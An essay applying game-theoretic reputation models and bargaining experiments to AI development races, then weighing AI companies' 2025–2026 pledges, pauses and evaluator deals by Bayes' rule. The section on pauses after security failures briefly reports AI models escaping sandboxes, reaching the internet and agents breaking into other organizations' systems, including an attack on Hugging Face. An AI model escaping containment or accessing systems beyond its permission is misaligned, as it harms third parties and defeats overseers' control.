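Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, construct a case in which a player's wish to look good destroys all the gains from dealing with that player. A mechanic can tell whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up, and the two are equally likely. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists see which repairs the mechanic did for earlier customers, but not whether they were necessary.

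Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the motorist and an honest mechanic, the wrong one is worth -2 to each, and motorists think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. If a good mechanic would be honest, motorists will hire as long as the chance of a bad one is at most 2/3. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, so eight in a row would raise the chance from 1% to 72%, and motorists would stop hiring the mechanic.

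After seven replacements, an honest mechanic who cares enough about future customers will do a tune-up even if the eighth car needs a new engine, because a bad mechanic would replace every engine. The eighth motorist foresees this and stays away. Since the business would then end after seven replacements, the mechanic has the same incentive after six. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody hires the mechanic.

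Something similar could happen if developers let the developer with the most advanced systems advise the rest on when to pause. The others might suspect it is a type that always recommends a pause to protect its lead. After several justified warnings, an honest adviser would be tempted to call a dangerous system safe to prove its good faith, and the others would have reason to stop listening before that happened.

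In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) find two main conditions for this result. Others must be able to avoid dealing with the player, and every action that would make them want to deal with it must sometimes look like the action of a bad type. Letting motorists see how well the repairs worked solves the problem only if that information is perfectly accurate. A possible type committed to honesty helps only if it is likely enough relative to the bad type.

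Rival developers can't opt out of a race, so the first condition fits advice and information sharing better than racing itself. Ely and Välimäki also show that players can avoid the loss when all of them care about the long run. Developers who expect to need advice again could accept some risk of bad advice to learn whether an adviser is honest, whereas a motorist who visits a mechanic only once has no reason to.

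### Gambling on the next result

Developers might also negotiate again before each generation, and race whenever the talks fail. Lee and Liu (2013), in *Gambling Reputation*, study repeated bargaining of this kind, where each failure reveals something about a player's strength. Their example is the drug company Merck, which refused to settle a series of lawsuits. It lost the first in 2005, with a verdict of $253 million, but won most of the later ones. It then settled another 27,000 cases for $4.85 billion, far less than experts had predicted.

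In Lee and Liu's model, a company faces a new claimant in each round. The claimant demands a sum, and if the company refuses, a court decides. Only the company knows whether its position is strong or weak, but later claimants can learn something about it from each verdict. In one example, a verdict costs the company 0, 2 or 4, with an average of about 1.85 if its position is strong and 2.15 if it is weak. Going to court costs the claimant 0.1.

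The company's reputation is the probability claimants assign to its position being strong. When this reputation is above 66%, claimants ask for little and the company settles. Just below 66%, they ask for more than the company will pay, and every case goes to court. A very patient company with a weak position and a reputation of 30% has a 17% to 22% chance of ever being lucky enough to pass 66%. As the company becomes more patient, it goes to court at lower reputations, so patience leads to more disputes.

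A developer that turns down a slowdown and trains its next model is making a similar gamble. A strong result would make its rivals expect to lose the next race and therefore accept worse terms, and a weak result would do the reverse. The reputation at stake is for capability, so refusing one deal need not mean that the developer is committed to refusing all of them. Bluffing gains it almost nothing if rivals start out nearly sure that it is weak, whereas rivals' belief in even a small chance that it is committed could help it a great deal.

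In Lee and Liu's model, each claimant faces the company only once, and a court case endangers nobody else. A rival AI developer would return for the next round with private information of its own, and each failed negotiation would lead to another dangerous race. Lee and Liu's results also assume that players respond only to the company's current reputation, and they note that many other outcomes become possible without that assumption.

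### Two lasting rivals

When two players are equally patient, a small chance that a player is committed often doesn't determine the outcome, partly because each may fear punishment for giving way. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, show that this fear can disappear if the players move one after the other. A player that has just seen its rival give way can respond as a committed type would, which gives it a high payoff now and improves its reputation. It would lose both benefits by punishing the rival, so the threat to punish is not believable.

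In *A two-sided reputation result with long-run players* (2013), either player may be committed. Unless the players' interests coincide, play comes to resemble a war of attrition with a single equilibrium. Suppose two developers need a common testing standard. Each gets 2 a year under its own standard, 1 under its rival's and 0 while they disagree, and both discount at 10% a year. If one has a 10% chance of being committed and the other 5%, the second concedes immediately with probability 1/2. Otherwise, each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 a year. This is much like Abreu and Gul's result, but it doesn't require a binding contract.

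If the players' interests do coincide, both get close to their best possible payoff when rounds are very frequent. The high-risk case is an example, since neither developer can do better than a joint slowdown. A small chance that each is committed to slowing down, and to punishing a rival that doesn't, would be enough to bring both close to the payoff from a joint slowdown. This result is much more hopeful than the one for the race in which stopping was permanent and each developer feared that the other was tough.

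These results leave out much of what makes AI races difficult. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet Atakan and Ekmekci's conditions, so their results do not settle what two possibly conditional developers would do when each still gains by racing while the other holds back. The results also require frequent rounds, but a generation of models takes months, and a disaster in one round would cancel all the later ones. The 2008 version of the two-sided result assumes that each player is either rational or committed to the one strategy it would most like to be known for. It remains open what happens when each developer thinks the other might be either conditional or tough.

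## What experiments show

These models are hard to test on real negotiations because outsiders can't tell which bargainers are committed. In a laboratory, economists can add computer players that never give way, and can tell everyone how many there are. Such experiments show that people imitate committed bargainers, at least when they know that some exist. Researchers have also run a simulated AI race with human players and then with language models, but neither version included added committed players, so the results are less informative about reputation.

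### Bargaining with computers that never give way

*Bargaining and Reputation* by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), which shares its title with Abreu and Gul's paper, tested the concession game directly. Some players were computers with fixed demands. Some of the human players imitated the computers, as the theory predicts, while others opened with a modest demand compatible with what the computers demanded. The theory was less accurate about the size of these effects. People made aggressive demands more often, and held out for longer, than it predicts.

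In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) let people change their demands during bargaining. Students in Oslo and Copenhagen took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that shrank by 10% after each round. In some sessions, everyone knew that each student had a 25% chance of facing a computer that always demanded 70%. In some sessions, either player could also end the talks, which gave each of them a third of the sum. This was slightly more than the 30% the computer offered, so by Compte and Jehiel's argument nobody should have imitated the computer when this option was available.

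The students' opening demands, leaving out the first three games to allow for learning, were as follows:

| Session | Students | Half or less | Over half, up to 2/3 | Over 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, no outside option | 96 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Computers and outside option | 96 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| No computers, no outside option | 40 | 35% | 54% | 11% |
| Outside option only | 40 | 34% | 56% | 10% |

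The share of students who demanded exactly 70% fell from 45% without the outside option to 13% with it. The researchers had planned the experiment around this comparison, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Between 10% and 13% of students asked for more than two thirds even when they had no good reason to, and kept doing so in later games although their opponents routinely refused. Heggedal and colleagues take this as an estimate of how many people are stubborn by nature. By that estimate, about a third of students were deliberately imitating the computer. The estimate of natural stubbornness may be too high, because in the sessions with neither computers nor outside options, only half of the students who opened with such a demand made another one in round three.

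These figures also show how imitation weakens a reputation. Suppose a student without an outside option hears an opening demand of 70%. The prior probability that the opponent is a computer is 25%, but 45% of human opponents make the same demand, so by Bayes' rule the demand raises that probability only to about 43%. When an outside option discourages imitation, the same demand raises it to about 72%.

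Without computer players, few students made greedy demands, and the outside option did not change how many did. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that the students had no shared expectation of how a stubborn player would behave. If nobody knows what a committed player would demand, there is no particular demand to imitate. AI developers are closer to this situation, because nobody has told them how many of their rivals are committed or what those rivals are committed to.

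In an extra set of sessions, the researchers revealed after each game whether the opponent had been human. This made little difference to how much students imitated the computers, which suggests that being able to hide that they were human was not the only reason they demanded 70%.

The outside option reduced delay but did not make bargaining more efficient. When students had the option, about 60% of pairs agreed immediately, but in another 16% to 18% the student who received the first offer walked away at once. Some students walked away from offers worth more than the option, apparently because they thought the offers unfair. A purely selfish player would never do this, and Compte and Jehiel's model leaves it out.

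The experiment tested outside options only against a greedy committed type, but Fanning and Wolitzky argued that less greedy types can still be worth imitating. In the sessions with computers, the share of students who asked for between a half and two thirds doubled when the outside option was available. Some of these students may have been imitating a less greedy type.

### Fairness as a source of commitment

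Some people insist on a fair division, and others can imitate them. Fanning and Kloosterman (2022) studied this in *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, using a game where only one player, the proposer, makes offers. The proposer suggests how to divide 100 chips and keeps making offers until the responder accepts. The chips lose 5% of their value each round.

If a few responders will never accept less than an equal payoff, a proposer whose low offer fails has more reason to think the responder is one of them, and so offers more. A selfish responder can foresee this and refuse low offers too. If delay reduces payoffs only slightly, the proposer should therefore offer nearly equal payoffs from the start. The Coase conjecture is the general form of this argument. Ronald Coase first made the argument about a seller who cannot keep prices high because buyers expect them to fall.

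The 2017 draft of the paper reports results for 236 students at the University of Virginia. Some played this repeated game, while others played an ultimatum game, in which the proposer makes a single offer and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. In half of the sessions, chips were worth three times as much to the proposer, so that equal payoffs required giving the responder 75 of the 100 chips. These are the averages over the last five matches:

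| | Repeated offers | Single offer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable first offer, equal chip values | 46 | 28 |
| Lowest acceptable first offer, proposer's chips worth triple | 72 | 36 |
| First offer, equal chip values | 46 | About the same |
| First offer, proposer's chips worth triple | 70 | 55 |

In the repeated game, 92% of agreements were within five chips of equal payoffs when chips had the same value for both players, and 97% were when the values differed. Most pairs agreed in the first round. When chips were worth three times as much to the proposer, responders earned 52% more than in the ultimatum game, so the chance to refuse and wait was valuable to them.

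The players' behavior after a refusal also fits the theory. Proposers raised their offers by around 10% on average after a failed first offer, while most responders with chips worth less than the proposer's did not change their minimum. But more people held out for exact equality than the theory predicts. When chips had equal values, 57% of responders initially insisted on at least 50 chips in the repeated game, compared with 20% in the ultimatum game. A selfish responder should have accepted anything above 47.5 chips rather than wait a round for 50. Fanning and Kloosterman suggest that people may have used rules of thumb instead of working out how much they would lose by waiting.

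Most earlier experiments on the Coase conjecture contradicted it. In several, sellers charged more when the theory predicted they would charge less. Fanning and Kloosterman argue that those experiments ignored players' concern for fairness, which gave some sellers a reason not to cut prices and let selfish sellers imitate them. Only one side makes offers in their own experiment, so it tests one-sided reputation, not the war of attrition between two players who may each be committed.

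It also helped that equal payoffs were the obvious fair outcome. Fanning and Kloosterman describe an experiment, published by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf in 1979, that had two obvious fair outcomes. Pairs of people had 12 minutes to divide the chance of winning a prize that was worth three times as much to one of them as to the other. They could exchange messages and propose any division. Some pairs agreed on a 50% chance each, while others gave the player with the smaller prize a 75% chance, which made their expected winnings equal.

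Roth and Malouf's result suggests that ideas of fairness can lead bargainers to incompatible commitments as well as to agreement. If the player with the larger prize insists on a 50% chance of winning and the other insists on 75%, both can sincerely believe their demands are fair, even though the demands add up to 125%.

The same could happen to the two developers who have to drop four training runs between them. Suppose each run is worth three times as much to the first developer as to the second. They could fairly split the runs equally, dropping two each, or split the financial loss equally, with the first dropping one and the second three. If each insists on the rule that favors it, they will drop only three runs in total, and the slowdown fails. A developer may therefore commit to a demand because it considers the demand fair, rather than out of greed or a desire to win the race.

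### An AI race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A player's own payoff for the round was:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
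|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A safe choice moved the player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further then won 100 points, or each won 50 if they were level.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the fraction of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. A setback did not hurt the rival, and the loser of the race faced no risk, whereas the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's models is shared.

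On their two main preregistered questions, the researchers expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected a separate measure of each person's attitude to risk to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held up. People chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

The rules may explain why the higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race where both players always play safe, each earns 59 points. If one of them instead plays unsafe once, that player wins outright and can expect about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 when it is 90%. The full maximum applies only to someone who plays unsafe in every round, so gaining a small lead carries little risk in either case. If both players always play unsafe, however, each can expect only 27 points at the lower maximum and 7 at the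 higher one.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after seeing these first results. In that treatment, people played unsafe 64% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the summary table and the text on effect sizes are consistent with more unsafe play at 10%.) The difference is modest and may partly reflect who took part, since about 69% of players in the added treatment were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. Once the analysis accounts for nationality and other characteristics, the direct effect of the maximum risk after the first round is no longer statistically significant.

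The paper's title refers to findings from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their planned predictions had failed. These analyses covered 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onward. In the simplest model that includes the history of play, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just played unsafe. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to play unsafe more often later.

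The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only if both players had just played safe. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' opening choices. Among players who had just played unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

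The effect of the rival's last move is also less certain in the researchers' preregistered statistical model, which they designed to test attitudes to risk. The model allows each pair to have its own general tendency towards unsafe play, and the effects of the rival's last move and of race position both narrowly miss statistical significance. Players may still have responded to each other, since a pair's general tendency may itself come from early reactions. But a cautious reader would treat both effects as ideas to test in a new experiment.

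Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread. Players either always play safe, always play unsafe, or copy the rival's last move after opening with a safe or an unsafe choice. When selection is strong, the most common strategy is to always play unsafe at 10% risk, to open unsafe and then copy at 60%, and to open safe and then copy at 90%. The model fits the human data best when selection is weak and players often change strategy at random, so it does not show that many people were following these rules.

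### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven versions of AI language models play the same game in races with two to five players. They compared the two-player results with the human data.

Researchers first checked whether the models understood the game by asking 41 short questions on topics such as the rules, the state of the race after some moves, and the payoff to expect. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its payoff. Giving models the correct arithmetic changed their later choices, and so did changing the answer labels, even though the game stayed the same. Someone who saw only the choices could easily mistake a calculation error for a tough strategy.

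Models that chose the unsafe option equally often overall could respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's moves and to their own position, so Pham and colleagues compared whole sequences of choices as well as averages. A player who alternates between safe and unsafe choices has the same average as one who switches permanently halfway through, but a rival would learn very different things from the two. People were more diverse than the models, whose policies were often extreme.

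The effect of adding players varied between models, and unsafe play did not steadily rise or fall with the number of players. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of having more rivals because the payoffs also changed with group size. When everyone plays safe in a round, each player gains 1 point in a two-player race but loses 0.2 points in a five-player race.

Pham and colleagues also gave some models a persona, such as an executive who believes companies do better through mutual restraint. This differs from adding a committed type, because a model with a persona can still change its behavior when its rival does. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

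### From players to companies

The bargaining experiments support the claim that people imitate a committed type when they know which type to imitate and expect to gain by it. They also suggest that people learn from refusals, since proposers raised their offers after being turned down. Neither race experiment can show whether players infer toughness from a rival's behavior. Someone who plays unsafe after a rival does may have concluded that the rival will never slow down, but may also be retaliating or trying to catch up in a race where half a step can decide who wins 100 points.

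The percentages are unlikely to carry over to companies. The race prize was worth £2, and students in the bargaining experiments typically earned about $25 to $35 for a whole session. A company has far more at stake, more time to think and several people who must approve a decision. These differences might make it less willing to reject a profitable deal as unfair, but they could also make it harder for the company to abandon a public position.

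Fairness can affect pay outside the laboratory too. Fanning and Kloosterman cite a study of TaskRabbit, an online market for odd jobs, in which employers sometimes privately hired several workers to do the same work in the same place. Workers who were paid less than their coworkers often renegotiated, and those who did ended up with the same wage as the best-paid worker. This makes it more plausible that rival companies would look for an equal division, though they would still have to agree on what to divide equally.

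Language models are poor stand-ins for companies because their choices in this game can depend on how a researcher labels the answers. The models' behavior would matter more directly if developers let AI systems negotiate for them, but even then the results for one model and prompt might not apply to another.

An experiment could test the theory of races more directly by adding computer players that never stop, telling people how common these computer players are, and making a disaster wipe out both players' earnings. Researchers could vary the share of computer players and see whether people's behavior changes near the trust thresholds in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They could also ask people after each round what kind of rival they think they face, which would help separate learning from retaliation.

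## What developers' pledges and pauses reveal about their type

Economists running a laboratory experiment can tell players how many of their opponents are computers, but an AI developer has to judge its rivals by what they publish, promise and delay. In 2025 and 2026 the leading companies rewrote their safety rules, called for slower progress, stopped training runs and let in outside evaluators. Bayes' rule shows how much each act should have changed rivals' beliefs about the company.

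### When an act is informative

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is committed to restraint, as a cautious or conditional type is. If the developer then does something that a committed developer would do with probability 0.9 and a rational imitator with probability 0.3, the chance that it is committed rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. If it instead makes a statement that a committed developer would make with probability 0.95 and an imitator with probability 0.9, the chance rises only to about 10.5%. These probabilities and the others used below are invented, because nobody has measured how often an imitator would do such things.

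An act is informative only if a committed developer is much more likely to take it than an imitator. A large sacrifice helps only when it deters imitators more than it deters committed developers. For example, an expensive safety program that attracts investors might appeal to both.

A second act with the same probabilities as the first would raise the chance from 25% to 50% if it were independent evidence. But if a single motive, such as an upcoming share offering, would lead an imitator to do both, the second act would add almost no evidence.

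### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A developer committed to pausing whatever its rivals did would never have made this change. Any rival that had believed Anthropic was that type had to stop believing it, unless it thought the company's type had changed. The new rule depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, not on whether its rivals hold back, so it does not describe a conditional type either. One would expect such a rule from a rational developer that slows down when its lead allows.

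The change gave Anthropic more freedom but put its reputation as the careful company at some risk. It may also be slight evidence of Anthropic's honesty, since a developer planning to break the promise later could have left it in place.

A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their rules depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities and allows it to adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

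These clauses contain only the half of a conditional type's rule that responds to a rival's carelessness. The companies do not promise more restraint if rivals show more. The clauses also permit a response without requiring one, and a rational developer would want to keep that freedom too. The companies gave up nothing by writing them, so the clauses are weak evidence of a conditional type. They are better evidence against a cautious type, which would have no use for such a clause.

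### What it costs to call for slower progress

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, and say that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

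Signing did not commit anyone to anything, so a developer of any type could have let its staff sign. It also did not show that the signatories wanted a slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google commented that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but that a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, but the other two depended on rivals and governments.

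Amodei's limit on a slowdown matches Anthropic's new rule on pausing. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed, and that if they went further, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to publish the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has less to lose from a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up. An analyst told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's credibility on safety, so the essay added to the value of what the company was selling. Amodei may have been sincere, but an imitator in his position might well have written much the same essay.

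His rivals replied within hours and gave up even less than he had. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. His second remark is more informative, because a developer hoping to pass for a cautious type would have left it out. Withholding a release would make nobody safer in Fudenberg and Koh's first model, where the danger comes from developing the technology and not from using it.

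Altman was more specific about the sacrifices involved. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes posts in which he said that safety measures had significant costs, that progress should be slower than it could be, and that OpenAI need not wait for legislation. He also put off OpenAI's share offering beyond the end of the year, citing safety work. Delaying an offering is a bigger sacrifice than posting on social media. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company had other reasons to avoid investors' questions.

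Zuckerberg was the least enthusiastic of the chief executives about a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models. A tough type might have said this, but so might a rational developer that was behind and did not want the leaders to write the rules.

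Politicians sounded more like a tough type. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Such refusals are also easy to make, because even a government that would accept a slowdown on good terms has every reason to sound uninterested before talks begin.

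On September 29, the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists its first promises as internal controls on models and an internal team to check that those controls work. The companies also promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord did not require anyone to slow down. Each company had a reason to sign whatever its type, since refusing would have annoyed the president and strengthened the case for binding rules. Companies that had disagreed about a slowdown two weeks earlier all signed, so rivals could learn little about a company's type from its signature.

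### Pauses after security failures

OpenAI gave up more by pausing training than by making any statement. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it resumed its largest planned run on August 28.

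In September another research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments and found several previously unknown ways out. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. It also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

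None of these decisions depended on what rivals did. OpenAI did not ask anyone else to stop in return, and it resumed once it was satisfied with its repairs. In that respect it behaved like a cautious type with a fixed limit.

A rational developer with no interest in restraint would probably also have paused training in OpenAI's position. OpenAI's agents were breaking into other organizations' systems, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Continuing would have invited lawsuits and regulation. If a cautious developer would have paused with probability 0.95 and a developer imitating caution with probability 0.8, the pause raises a 10% prior that OpenAI is cautious to only 11.7%.

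The pauses count against the strictest version of a tough type, which never slows down for any reason. They are weak evidence against a tough type that stops only to fix problems that would delay it more later, since a developer that firmly intends to win the race could still pause for 11 days to make repairs.

A pause would have been more convincing if no failure had prompted it, or if it had continued after the repairs. The shelved release comes closer, because OpenAI gave up revenue from a finished model. But selling a model that its own researchers thought unsafe would have been risky even for a company that did not care about its reputation among rivals.

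### Letting in outside evaluators

The September promises to give evaluators access were easy to make, but rivals could check whether developers kept them. A developer that never intended to grant access would eventually have to grant it anyway or be seen to fall short.

Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then gave way on much of this. It announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

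OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds the access nothing like an employee's. The terms differ as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company hardware, office space and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Models, data and records selected for each assessment, without the internal messaging system |
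| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | A narrow scope agreed in advance, with Apollo free to talk only to approved staff |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can question in public | Redactions of confidential material, and no public results from Transluce on internal-only models |

Apollo's team has four months and Transluce has six weeks. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators mainly to check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, but none of the four assessments has that purpose. Mikita Balesni said that while he was at OpenAI, he asked colleagues why they were negotiating over access that Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni may not be a neutral witness, because OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two other safety researchers. OpenAI told NPR in a statement that no standards exist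 yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR via Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

By early December, Anthropic had largely kept its promise and OpenAI had kept only part of Altman's. Suppose a developer committed to openness had an 80% chance of granting employee-like access by then, and an imitator had a 30% chance. If the prior probability that a developer is committed is 10%, granting access raises it to 23% and failing to grant it lowers it to 3%. The 3% figure is too low if OpenAI's program is a first stage.

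Anthropic's record has flaws too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. METR comes close to having full editorial control, but SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, still needs approval to publish. Another partner, Accenture, is a consulting firm that helps other companies adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is a large sum, but a company that sells itself as trustworthy may expect to earn it back.

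A developer can also be open with evaluators without slowing down. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The finding was awkward for a company that had called for a slower pace, and an imitator would have had some reason to keep METR from seeing the data. But investors may have read the finding as good news.

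### Anthropic's six-week delay

After the September essay, the investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the call was a bid for favorable regulation or an election tactic. Sacks was hostile to the idea, but his test was sensible, since a developer gives up more by slowing down alone than by asking for a law.

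Anthropic went some way towards meeting it. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced voluntary measures and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, including people who led work on capabilities, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports.

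The six-week delay did not depend on what any rival did, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called it substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, Anthropic gave up 12% to 23% of a typical lead over China. Google showed no sign of waiting, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four new Gemini models between mid-October and November 18.

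This announcement is the strongest evidence of restraint in the record, though an imitator might have done the same. Anthropic had completed its share offering on November 19 and raised $81 billion, so it no longer needed the announcement to sell those shares. But Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the share price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. On the day of the announcement, it rose 15.9% to $106.45. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but if investors do reward this kind of caution, a developer that cares only about its share price would practice it too.

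Rivals also cannot easily check what Anthropic gave up. They have to take its word that the run would otherwise have begun in November, and a company that was not ready could describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. METR's team might be able to settle this. Until someone does, a rival might reasonably think a committed developer only twice as likely as an imitator to make such an announcement. A prior probability of 10% that Anthropic is committed would then rise to 18%.

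Anthropic's other measure was a much smaller sacrifice. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. If there are six generations of models, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic would lose so little by waiting that a developer merely imitating a committed type would hardly hesitate to do the same.

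Amodei wants the law to require Anthropic and its rivals to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was willing to wait alone for between a sixth and a quarter of that time. The difference is consistent with a developer that prefers to stop only if the others stop, as in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case. It is also consistent with a leader that wants the law to hold back the companies behind it.

### The case that nobody is committed

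All of these acts are consistent with the view that no leading developer is committed to anything and that each did what suited it at the time. On this reading, Anthropic dropped a promise when competition made it harder to keep, and adopted new restraints when the public was alarmed and investors valued safety. OpenAI paused when its systems leaked and resumed when it had repaired them. Google DeepMind's leader praised a slower pace while Google kept releasing models.

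A committed type follows its rule even when the rule becomes inconvenient, but these companies changed theirs within a year. According to Diario TI, Anthropic describes its November measures as experiments, so it remains free to end them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. One would expect a rational player with several goals to behave this way.

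This reading is compatible with sincere concern. A developer that has come to fear a disaster will choose to slow down somewhat even if no rule forces it to. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building AI, and a player that changes course on new evidence is responding to incentives. His conduct may therefore reveal a good deal about his preferences without revealing any commitment.

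The reading is plausible, but the record cannot prove it, because some commitments have not been tested. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If that is a fixed limit, Anthropic is a cautious type that has not yet reached it. Until it does, it will act just as a rational developer would, and its rivals will learn nothing about the commitment.

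Developers have also had little chance to learn which of their rivals are tough enough never to agree to a joint slowdown. No developer is publicly known to have received a specific offer of one, let alone refused it.

Anthropic may face a harder test in January. It has said that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Suppose that by then a rival had released a much stronger model, Anthropic's share price was falling, and METR had confirmed that the new run was ready to start. If a cautious developer would extend the delay with probability 0.8 and an imitator with probability 0.1, an extension would raise an observer's probability that Anthropic is cautious from 10% to 47%.

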